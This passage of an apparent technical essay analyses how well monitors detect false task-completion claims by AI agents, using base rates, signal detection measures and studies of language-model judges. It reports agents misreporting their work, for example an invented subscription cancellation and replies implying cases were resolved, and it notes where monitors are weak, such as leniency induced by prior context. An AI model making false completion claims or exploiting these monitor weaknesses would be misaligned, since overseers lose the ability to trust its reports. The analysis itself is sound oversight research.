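| Domain | Before the verdict | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 11% false | 43% false | 5.3% false |
| Retail | 12% false | 45% false | 5.7% false |
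| Telecom | 0.4% false | 2.4% false | 0.2% false |

In telecom, about 40 out of 41 flagged claims are true. A flagged telecom claim is even less likely to be false than an airline claim that the monitor did not flag. If an operator sent every flag from all three domains to the same reviewers, the reviewers would spend much of their time on telecom. They would find more false claims in that time by checking airline claims at random.

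The telecom figure is also the least certain. It is based on only fifteen false claims, so chance alone could put the probability that a flagged claim is false anywhere from about 1.4% to 4%. If all the ambiguous telecom runs were false claims, the figure would be about 14%.

For a flag to be right more often than wrong, the likelihood ratio must exceed the number of true claims per false one, which is about 8 in airline and 240 in telecom. Higher sensitivity alone can't meet the telecom threshold, because raising it from 60% to 100% would only increase the ratio from 6 to 10. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.25% at 60% sensitivity, or to about 0.4% at 100% sensitivity.

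Meehl and Rosen made this argument about psychological tests in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* (1955). They showed that a valid test can still lead to more wrong decisions than going by the base rate alone. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Because attacks are such a small part of network activity, a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how rarely it raises false alarms.

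OpenAI's monitoring is an extreme case. Its monitor reserves the highest severity level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, only false positives and synthetic tests have ever triggered that level, so the positive predictive value of such a flag on real traffic has been zero so far. One would expect this even from a very good monitor when the behaviour has rarely or never happened.

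A flag is also less likely to be right when agents improve. Suppose the odds that a claim is false are a quarter as high for a new airline agent as for the old one. Precision, the share of flags that are right, then falls from 43% to 16%, although the monitor is as good as before. An operator who tracked only precision might conclude that the monitor had broken.

The odds form makes it easy to use local information, such as whether an agent has a cheating neighbour. If the example monitor had the same likelihood ratio of 6 for cheating in Vaid's networks, its flags would be right 11% of the time for agents without a cheating neighbour and 82% of the time for agents with one.

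Two monitors' likelihood ratios can be multiplied in the same way, but only if their errors are independent among true claims and among false ones. Two independent flags with a ratio of 6 each would raise the probability that a telecom claim is false from 0.4% to 13%. Two language models that read the same transcript will often make the same mistakes, so the second flag is weaker evidence than the first.

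### Checking published precision

A simple identity connects the measures that papers on monitors usually report:

sensitivity × base rate = positive predictive value × flag rate

Both sides equal the number of hits divided by the total number of claims. In the running example, 60% of 7% is 4.2%, and so is 31% of 13.5%. Dividing the right-hand side by the sensitivity gives the base rate of the test set, even if the paper doesn't state it.

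If a paper reports specificity instead of the flag rate, the base rate can still be calculated with Bayes' rule. Yang and colleagues give the share of work reports that contain an unfaithful claim, but evaluating a monitor of individual claims requires the rate per claim. Their detector, tested on 2,356 claims, had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 97.8% and a precision of 90.9%. That precision means the odds that a flagged claim is unfaithful are about 10 to 1. Dividing by the likelihood ratio of a flag, about 39, gives odds of about 0.26 before the flag, or a base rate of about 20%. The figures for their simpler baseline monitor imply the same rate. With about six claims per report, as many as 73% of the reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim if these were spread at random. Only 37% did, so unfaithful claims must be concentrated in some of the reports.

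The identity is most useful for comparing monitors. Advani compared a small trained classifier (the detector) with the best language-model judge. Each flagged its most suspicious 5%, 10% or 20% of runs for human review. At 10%, the detector caught 72% of the false claims with a precision of 50%, and the judge caught 13% with a precision of 58%. On these figures, the judge misses far more false claims, but its flags seem slightly more likely to be correct.

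The identity gives a base rate of 50% × 10% ÷ 72%, or 6.9%, for the detector, and 58% × 10% ÷ 13%, or 45%, for the judge. The rates differ because the two monitors were tested on different mixtures of claims. The detector's rate matches the full corpus, while the judge's rate matches a balanced set of roughly 95 false claims and 105 true ones that Advani built for testing judges. On that set, a judge that flagged claims at random would have had a precision of about 45%.

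The same numbers give the false-alarm rate, which is the flag rate times the share of flags that are wrong, divided by the share of claims that are true. The last column of the table shows what each monitor's precision would be at a common base rate of 7%.

| Monitor and flag rate | Sensitivity | Reported precision | Implied base rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
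| Detector, 5% | 51% | 72% | 7% | 1.5% | 34 | 72% |
| Detector, 10% | 72% | 50% | 7% | 5.4% | 13 | 50% |
| Detector, 20% | 89% | 31% | 7% | 15% | 6 | 31% |
| Judge, 5% | 6% | 56% | 47% | 4% | 1.5 | 10% |
| Judge, 10% | 13% | 58% | 45% | 8% | 1.7 | 11% |
| Judge, 20% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 16% | 1.6 | 10% |

At the corpus's base rate, the judge's precision falls from 58% to about 11%. The detector catches far more false claims than the judge and raises fewer false alarms, so it is the better monitor at any base rate.

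Advani's comparison of sensitivity at equal flag rates is also uneven, this time to the judge's disadvantage. When 45% of the claims are false and a monitor may flag only 10% of all claims, even a perfect monitor can catch no more than 22% of the false ones. The detector did not face this limit. At the corpus's base rate, the judge would flag only 8% of the claims at the threshold that gave it 13% sensitivity. Lowering the threshold until the judge flagged 10% would raise its sensitivity to about 16%, based on the next row of the table. The detector would then catch about four and a half times as many false claims as the judge, instead of the five and a half times calculated from the published figures.

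The detector's reported figures probably overstate how well it would do on new tasks. Advani tested it on several splits of the data and doesn't state which one the comparison uses. Its AUROC was 0.940 on a random split, in which the same tasks can appear in training and testing, and 0.825 when no task appeared in both. If the suspicion scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.940 implies sensitivities of 51%, 72% and 88% at the three flag rates. These are almost exactly what Advani reports, so the figures very likely come from the random split. With an AUROC of 0.825, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 45% and a precision of about 31% at a flag rate of 10%. The detector would still catch more than three times as many false claims as the judge, at about the same false-alarm rate.

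Differences between the domains may also have helped the detector. Telecom supplies 44% of the true claims in the corpus but only 2% of the false ones. A rule that flagged every airline and retail claim and passed every telecom claim would catch 98% of the false claims, with a false-alarm rate of 56%. Its likelihood ratio would be 1.75, about the same as the judge's, although the rule ignores everything the agent did. A detector trained on all three domains can learn to score telecom conversations as safe. That helps sort a mixed stream of claims, but it doesn't help determine which of two airline refunds went through. Testing a monitor's ability to do that requires measuring its sensitivity and false-alarm rate within each domain.

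## Measuring how well a monitor discriminates, apart from how strict it is

Signal detection theory separates how well a monitor discriminates, measured by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), from how readily it flags, measured by the criterion, c. Both are calculated from the monitor's hit rate (its sensitivity) and its false-alarm rate.

### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that everything the monitor has noticed about a claim adds up to a single level of suspicion. In the standard version, suspicion follows a bell curve for true claims and another of the same width, centered higher, for false claims. The curves overlap because some true claims look more suspicious than some false ones. The monitor flags every claim whose suspicion exceeds a threshold.

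Measure suspicion in standard deviations, with the center of the true claims at 0, the center of the false claims at d′ and the threshold at k. The function z turns a share of a bell curve into a distance from its center, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims above the threshold, so z(false-alarm rate) = −k. By the same reasoning, z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

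d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates, this is:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

When c is 0, the monitor misses false claims at the same rate as it flags true ones. A strict monitor, which flags readily, has a negative c, and a lenient one has a positive c.

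The monitor in the running example has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, its d′ is 1.53 and its c is 0.51. That value of c means the monitor is fairly lenient. The table shows what would happen if only its threshold changed.

| c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's J | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 41% | 4% | 0.37 | 10.6 |
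| 0.51 (as in the example) | 60% | 10% | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 78% | 22% | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| −0.50 | 90% | 39% | 0.50 | 2.3 |

All four rows have the same d′, but J and the likelihood ratio change from row to row. Two monitors with the same d′ can therefore have different values of J if their thresholds differ.

Advani's trained detector behaves much as the model predicts. As the share of runs it flagged rose from 5% to 10% to 20%, J rose from 0.50 to 0.74 and c fell from 1.1 to 0.5 to −0.1, but d′ stayed between 2.2 and 2.3. The best language-model judge had a d′ of only 0.2 to 0.3 at the same flag rates.

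### The ROC curve

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve is a diagonal line for a monitor that cannot discriminate, and it bends further toward the top left corner for a better monitor. At that corner, the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. The area under the curve is called the AUROC.

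In the standard model, the AUROC follows directly from d′. The difference between the suspicion of a random false claim and that of a random true claim has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

z(AUROC) = d′ ÷ √2

The example monitor's d′ of 1.53 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86.

Drawing the curve requires a graded score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Advani asked each judge whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, from 0 to 1. The suspicion score was the judge's confidence if it answered no, and one minus its confidence if it answered yes. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.54. At a neutral threshold, a judge with that d′ would catch 61% of the false claims and flag 39% of the true ones.

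The formula for d′ fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. In one test by Rosset and colleagues, their Universal Verifier monitor caught every failed run and rejected 28% of the successful ones. The reported rates are consistent with 59 failed and 81 successful runs. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which Hautus examined in a 1995 paper. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the totals of failed and successful runs. The hit rate becomes 59.5/60 instead of 59/59, and d′ is 2.96.

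That number depends heavily on the size of the test. If the monitor had missed a single failure, d′ would have been 2.52. If it had caught 590 out of 590 failures with the same false-alarm rate, d′ would have been 3.7. When a monitor catches every failure, the corrected d′ is closer to a lower limit than to a measurement.

### What a better model did to WebJudge

WebJudge assesses whether web agents completed their tasks. It extracts key points from the task, picks out relevant screenshots, and has a language model decide from these and the list of actions whether the agent succeeded. Rosset and colleagues tested it on CUAVerifierBench, their collection of labelled runs, with OpenAI's o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2, keeping the prompts and the selection of screenshots the same. On the 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, accuracy fell from 0.72 with o4-mini to 0.64 with GPT-5.2.

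The table converts their figures so that a failed run is the positive class. It counts hits across all failed runs, including any in which the agent did not claim success.

| | With o4-mini | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.77 | 1.48 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.44 | 0.18 |
| d′ | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| c | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.36 |
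| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2 caught about 9 more of the 59 failures than the old judge did and wrongly rejected about 19 more of the 81 successes. Most of this difference is a shift toward strictness, and discrimination barely changed. If the old judge had been strict enough to reject 57% of the successes, as GPT-5.2 did, the standard signal detection model predicts that it would have caught 92% of the failures. GPT-5.2 caught 93%, a difference of about one run.

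With so few runs, these estimates are rough. If we treat the two versions as having judged separate sets of runs, the 95% interval for the change in d′ is about −0.6 to 0.8, and the interval for the change in c is about −1.0 to −0.3. The judge almost certainly became stricter, but its discrimination could also have improved by half a standard deviation without our being able to detect it in this sample.

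Rosset and colleagues made the same change on a second set, 106 runs labelled by external annotators, and also upgraded the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Each cell shows the value before and after the upgrade.

| Judge and test set | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, in-house | 0.78 → 0.93 | 0.33 → 0.57 | 1.21 → 1.30 | −0.17 → −0.83 | 0.72 → 0.64 |
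| WebJudge, external | 0.60 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.29 | 1.43 → 1.20 | 0.46 → −0.04 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| WebVoyager, in-house | 0.55 → 0.90 | 0.24 → 0.44 | 0.83 → 1.43 | 0.29 → −0.57 | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| WebVoyager, external | 0.40 → 0.72 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.92 → 1.50 | 0.71 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.74 |

After the upgrade, WebJudge was stricter on both sets, but its d′ changed little. Its accuracy fell by 8 points on the in-house set, where about 42% of runs were failures, and rose by 10 points on the external set, where about 84% were. Greater strictness raised accuracy only on the external set because failures were much more common there. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have drawn opposite conclusions about the upgrade from the two sets. The external figures are weaker evidence, because that set contains only about 17 successes and its annotators had revised their labels after seeing the Universal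 Verifier's reasoning.

WebVoyager's judge also became stricter, but its d′ rose by about 0.6 on both sets. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) suggests a shortcut that treats a joint rise in hits and false alarms as a change in bias, and a rise in false alarms with a fall in hits as a loss of discrimination. Hits and false alarms rose together for both judges, so distinguishing WebJudge's case from WebVoyager's requires calculating d′ rather than relying on this shortcut.

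Monitors that are about equally strict can still differ in how well they discriminate. The Universal Verifier and the upgraded WebJudge both ran on GPT-5.2. On the in-house runs, the Universal Verifier averaged a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.32. Its c of −0.93 is close to the upgraded WebJudge's −0.83, but its d′ of about 2.8 is more than twice as high. The exact d′ is unreliable because the hit rate is so close to 1, but the gap supports Rosset and colleagues' view that the advantage comes from the monitor's design and not from the model.

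Upgrading a judge to a newer model can make it stricter or more lenient, and can also change how well it discriminates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined three cases in which a newer version of a model replaced the old one as judge. Discrimination improved in two cases and collapsed in the third. One new judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on specially constructed examples, but by only 0.11 on a broader pool. Another comparison, on 48 code reviews, found a shift of 0.79 standard deviations toward leniency with no loss of discrimination. An operator who upgrades a monitor therefore has to remeasure both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate.

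### When the two curves have different widths

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among true claims as among false ones. If it doesn't, d′ changes with the threshold. Suppose that suspicion varies 1.6 times as much among true claims, and that the centers of the two curves differ by twice the standard deviation for false claims.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ from the formula |
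|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 84% | 27% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 11% | 1.3 |
| 16% | 3% | 0.9 |

All four thresholds are on the same monitor, but the formula makes the strictest look more than twice as discriminating as the most lenient.

A tester with graded scores can check for this by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). If both curves are bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line whose slope, s, is the spread of the true claims divided by the spread of the false ones. A slope of 1 means that the widths are equal. For other slopes, a measure called d_a replaces d′:

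d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

It equals 1.5 in all four rows of the table. It is also related to the AUROC in the same way that d′ is in the standard model.

Unequal widths are common in at least one kind of language-model judgment. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 8,000 factual questions at seven settings, for 168,000 trials. It used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as evidence that the answer was correct. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and often between 0.5 and 0.65 for the two models trained to follow instructions. Correct answers were the positive class, so a slope below 1 means the evidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. Swapping the classes turns a slope of 0.63 into 1.6, the ratio in the table. (The paper's printed formula for d_a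 attaches s to the hit rate, which is right only if s is the inverse ratio.)

These were models' probabilities for their own trivia answers, not a monitor's suspicion about an agent's work, so monitors may not have the same slope. But the possibility matters for WebJudge, because its yes-or-no verdicts provide only one point per model, which is too few to estimate a slope. With a slope of 1.6, its d_a would have fallen from 1.11 to 0.89 after the upgrade. With the inverse slope, it would have risen from 1.26 to 1.64. Whether the judge's discrimination stayed the same therefore depends on the slope. The evidence that it became stricter does not, since it rejected 52% of all runs before the upgrade and 72% after.

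Cacioli mainly tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, shifts only the threshold, and found that it does not. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, c rose steadily, but the AUROC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not learned anything, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. The AUROC rose because a higher temperature changed the answers and spread out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate by probability. A monitor's temperature doesn't alter the claim it judges, but it can alter the reasoning the monitor writes before its verdict, so temperature is a poor way to adjust strictness.

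### What moves a language model's criterion

If d′ and c measure separate things, some changes should move c without changing d′. One candidate is telling the judge how common each class is. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with six open-weight models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. Laubrock used the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human" as the evidence, calculated d′ from its AUROC, and calculated c with the threshold at zero, where both answers are equally likely.

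Raising the stated share of AI texts in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and never shifted it the other way. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. The table gives the average size of the changes, regardless of direction.

| Change to the prompt | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts: 20% or 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
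| Order of the two answer options | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Any sentence about the share, or none | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The criterion moved much more than d′, but d′ changed by more than chance would explain in 28 of the 72 comparisons, though in no consistent direction. Laubrock's models were also poor judges. After assistant training, their d′ on the same plain prompt ranged from −1.01 to 0.68, so an average change of 0.14 is not negligible. The experiment can't show whether a prompt would change a much larger d′.

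A negative d′ means that human texts look more AI-like to the judge than AI texts do. The choice of threshold can't cause or fix this. Scoring such a judge only by its final answers could easily hide the problem, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

The models also used the stated share of AI texts badly. By Bayes' rule, raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds that a text is by an AI by 16. If the difference in log-probability is read as the model's log-odds, the untrained models multiplied the odds by between 1.2 and 4. Five of the six assistants multiplied them by between about 40 and more than 50,000, and one of these five shifted its log-odds by about half as much when the prompt named the human share first. Telling a monitor that 7% of claims are false, rather than 50%, will probably make it more lenient, but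 the operator can't rely on the adjustment being the right size.

One model labeled 89% of the short chat messages AI-written with the answers in one order and none of them with the other order, though the order should not matter. Laubrock removed this source of variation by averaging the scores over both orders.

Instruction wording has effects of similar size. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70% of four judges' verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. Nearly all had accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%, but longer, more detailed prompts made the judges stricter. The measured leniency rate was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with a long one that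 included examples. Adding rules to a monitor's prompt to make it more careful may mostly move its threshold.

Some models lose accuracy when asked to be strict or lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of worked solutions. Asking for leniency lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10 points, and asking for strictness lowered Phi-4-mini's by 12, while Qwen3-14B's varied by less than a tenth of a point across six such personas. Accuracy alone can't show whether the losses came from a changed threshold or from worse discrimination. Cacioli separated the two and found that a cautious system prompt hardly moved the criterion (by 0.11 at most) but lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. The prompt also made the models refuse about one question in ten. Telling a model to be careful is therefore not a dependable way to set its threshold.

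#### Longer reports from the agent

A monitor's strictness can also depend on what the agent writes. Chen and colleagues gave five language models 19 restaurant recommendations to audit. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. When one was broken, the evidence always included the customer review that revealed the problem. The experimenters varied the agent's account of its own work, from no account to an eight-step report claiming that it had rechecked the requirement in question. They also varied whether each review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. With repetitions, the experiment produced 4,551 usable verdicts.

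The auditors became more suspicious when given a confident account. The table shows the pooled results without labels on the reviews.

| Agent's account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 | 0.80 |
| Short summary | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 | 0.75 |
| Step by step | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 | 0.70 |
| Step by step, with claimed recheck | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 | 0.70 |

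Qwen3-next-80b rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when there was no account and 96% with the longest one, while the two Claude Opus models went from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. In about 60% of the false alarms, the auditors said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. They stopped giving this reason when the reviews had labels. Labels also lowered Qwen's false-alarm rate with the longest account to 65%, but three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew more detailed.

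Chen and colleagues conclude that the whole fall in accuracy comes from the criterion. False alarms clearly rose, but the evidence that d′ stayed the same is weaker than it appears in the table. With detailed accounts, the auditors caught all of the roughly 285 flawed recommendations, so the log-linear correction determines the reported d′. Ten times as many verdicts with the same rates would have given a d′ of about 3.3. The perfect hit rate makes a large loss of discrimination unlikely, but it does not rule out a gain. The errors were also plainly visible, so the study did not test whether a polished account helps an agent hide a false claim that is hard to check.

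Earlier material in the monitor's context can instead make it more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found this effect in three models that checked worked solutions after seeing an earlier episode in which an error was found and repaired. The paper detected no gain in d′ but notes that this does not rule one out, and 13 of 15 estimates were positive. When the hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from separate sets of cases, the standard error of a change in d′ is exactly twice that of a change in c, because d′ is the difference of two z values and c is half their sum. An experiment can therefore easily detect a shift in strictness but miss an equally large change in discrimination.

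#### Moving the criterion on purpose

Dong and colleagues came closest to moving the criterion by itself. They studied when models decide to act, for example by calling a tool, so a hit is acting when action is warranted. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that was associated with answering "yes", then added a multiple of it while the model was working. On When2Call, a benchmark about calling tools, this lowered Mistral-Small-24B's c from 0.39 to −0.13. The model called the tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, and its accuracy fell by 3 points. These results are weak evidence that discrimination stays constant, because they considered only multiples that kept d′ within 25% of its original value.

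Their next experiment avoids much of this problem. They trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, then tested them on six benchmarks not used in the training. The criterion moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score. The AUROC, which they could compute on five of the benchmarks, changed by no more than about 0.01. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and generally fell where it had already been too ready, as it should if only the threshold changed. In contrast, training the models on correct answers improved discrimination and also moved the criterion, but the gain in discrimination didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

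Part of a monitor's c may be a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake, so "no" meant opposite things in the two questions. Four models that had seemed reluctant to act turned out mainly to prefer the answer "no". A monitor's builder can run the same check by asking "Is the task done?" and "Did the agent fail?" about the same claims.

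The criterion also depends on the task. Across 18 models, the criterion on Dong and colleagues' own questions had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the criterion on When2Call. Discrimination carried over better, and the models' rankings on it were related on three of four outside benchmarks. So a monitor that is suitably strict when judging refund tasks may be far too strict when judging coding tasks.

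### When to use d′, AUROC, J or the raw rates

Many monitors give only a verdict, or a verdict with a confidence that hardly varies. The ROC curve then has a single point joined to two corners by straight lines, and the area under it is (1 + J)/2, which equals balanced accuracy. This area is 0.75 for the example monitor, while the standard model implies 0.86 for a graded version of the same monitor. Comparing AUROC between a monitor that gives only verdicts and one that gives scores is therefore unfair to the verdict-only monitor.

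Asking for a confidence rating doesn't always help. When Qwen3-next-80b wrongly rejected a recommendation in Chen and colleagues' study, its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100, compared with 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma-3-27b's confidence differed by almost 16 points between the two cases, which is enough to be useful. If the developer provides access to the probabilities of the model's answers, these give a finer scale, as in Laubrock's study. Otherwise it is safer to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with J as a summary.

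Another objection is that the evidence may not follow bell curves. In Cacioli's data, two ways of estimating the ratio of the widths gave 0.63 and 0.88 for the same model, which suggests some other shape. For another model, d_a was 1.97 under one grouping of the scores and about 1.5 under another. Dong and colleagues found that models responded to whether an action would help, but hardly to how much, and that a simple step predicted their answers as well as a smooth curve did. When scores are available, using the AUROC is a good way to meet this objection, because it depends only on how the monitor ranks the claims. Cacioli's AUROC values were stable under both groupings.

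The AUROC has a different weakness because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. The monitor from the table of unequal widths and a monitor with equal widths and a d′ of 1.5 both have an AUROC of about 0.86. If false claims are rare and the operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 2%, the equal-width monitor catches 29% of the false claims and the unequal-width monitor catches 10%. If 7% of claims are false, about half of the equal-width monitor's flags would be right, compared with about a quarter of the other's. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the unequal-width monitor does better, catching 98% of the false claims compared with 93%. When two ROC curves cross like this, no single number can rank the monitors, and the operator should compare hit rates at the false-alarm rates they can tolerate.

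AUROC also gives no information about the threshold in use. A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still flag nothing, in which case its J is 0. For a monitor that will run exactly as tested, J and the two raw rates describe performance better than d′ or AUROC do. WebJudge's J fell from 0.45 to 0.36 after the upgrade, a real loss for anyone who used its verdicts unchanged. Its d′ stayed nearly constant, which suggests that adjusting the threshold could recover most of the loss without going back to the old model.

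## Choosing the evidence the monitor sees

Moving a monitor's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence can reduce both, because it widens the gap between the suspicion scores of false and true claims. A monitor checking a refund could read the agent's final reply, the full record of its steps, screenshots, or the payment database.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
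|---|---|---|
| Final reply | What the agent told the customer | Everything the agent did |
| Record of steps | The commands the agent issued and the responses it got | Changes that failed without an error message |
| Screenshots | What was on the screen at certain moments | Unsaved work, stored data and anything off screen |
| Live state | Whether the refund is in the database | How the agent got there and what it told the customer |

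If a true claim and a false one look identical in the evidence, no monitor can tell them apart, however good its model is.

### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this limit on a simulated support desk. A scripted agent handles each refund request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates to a human, and replies. A program then alters one step of a correct run and replays the rest. The label is therefore certain, and every faulty run has a matching correct run, called its clean parent.

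The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. One judge was the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, given only the request and the final reply. Another was the same model, given every step and told to check each one against the procedure. The table gives the share of runs each judge flagged and, in parentheses, its paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share it flagged of the clean runs they were made from.

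| Fault | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice instead of reading the policy | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds more than the authorized amount | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before acting | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
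| Adds an invented statement to the reply | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |
| None (clean runs) | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults do not change the reply. The reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76% on them, but it flagged the clean parents just as often, so this recall does not show that it detected the faults. Its recall depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly escalated because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that can occur only in a refund therefore had high recall. When Mohammadi reran the prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four faults fell to 20% to 26%, although the judge's input had not changed.

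Paired discrimination is Youden's J with each faulty run compared to its own clean version. Ordinary J overstates how well the reply-only judge detects faults. The judge's overall recall of 61% and false-alarm rate of 33% give a J of 0.28, but its paired discrimination is only 0.16, because the faults were concentrated in the kinds of request that it tended to flag anyway. Natural runs have no clean versions, but a tester can partly control for differences between requests by comparing true and false claims about the same task.

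### Checking the steps and checking the reply

The step judge's results on the first four faults are perfect, with no false alarms in 100 clean runs, though a sample this small can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Mohammadi later tested all four combinations of evidence and instruction, using 141 clean runs, to find out whether the extra evidence or the stricter instruction was responsible.

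| What the judge saw | What it had to check | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, invented statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Reply | 23% | 0 | 0.14 |
| Reply | Each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| All steps | Reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| All steps | Each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.18 |

A monitor had to see the steps to detect the first four faults, and the instruction improved detection further. Neither helped much with invented statements. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The step judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. The step judge caught an invented voucher in 8 of 8 runs, but caught the other three invented sentences in only 1 of 42.

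For a monitor of completion claims, this is the most worrying result, because an invented cancellation is a false completion and many of the other faults are not. In 125 of the 200 runs with an unchanged reply, the agent broke the procedure but the customer still got the right outcome, so the claim was true. In the other 75, the agent refunded too much but reported the correct amount, so the claim was false. Counting those 75 and the 50 invented statements as false claims, the step judge flagged 84 of 125 false claims (67%) and 125 of 225 true ones (56%). These rates don't apply elsewhere, because the program set the mixture of faults. The judge was also following its instructions, which were to audit procedure. An operator who wants to know whether claims are true has to ask the judge to check that instead.

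A sensible addition would be a separate check that matches each statement in the reply to a step that supports it. Mohammadi did not test one. A rule-based program used on the same runs shows why this check would need a language model. The program's eight rules caught every fault of four types with no false alarms, but they caught none of the invented statements because none of them covers the reply.

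Natural failures were also harder for the step-checking judge to catch than injected ones. Mohammadi let the same Qwen model act as the agent in 60 runs, 13 of which were failures according to the rules or the outcome, all early stops. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 failures and 4 of the other 47 runs. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 but also 18 of the 47. In the seven failures that the step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing more and sent a reply that reads as if it had resolved the case. The sample is tiny and the labels can't be used to identify two of the fault types, but these seven runs resemble false completions in practice more than any of the injected failures do.

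### Language-model judges on natural false claims

Advani tested judges on natural false claims from tau2-bench, using the balanced set of about 200 runs described earlier. The judges saw the full transcript, a version without the closing message, or a version without any of the agent's own words. Advani also varied the prompt by giving the judges a checklist, telling them to go through the run turn by turn, or adding the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

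| Version or prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
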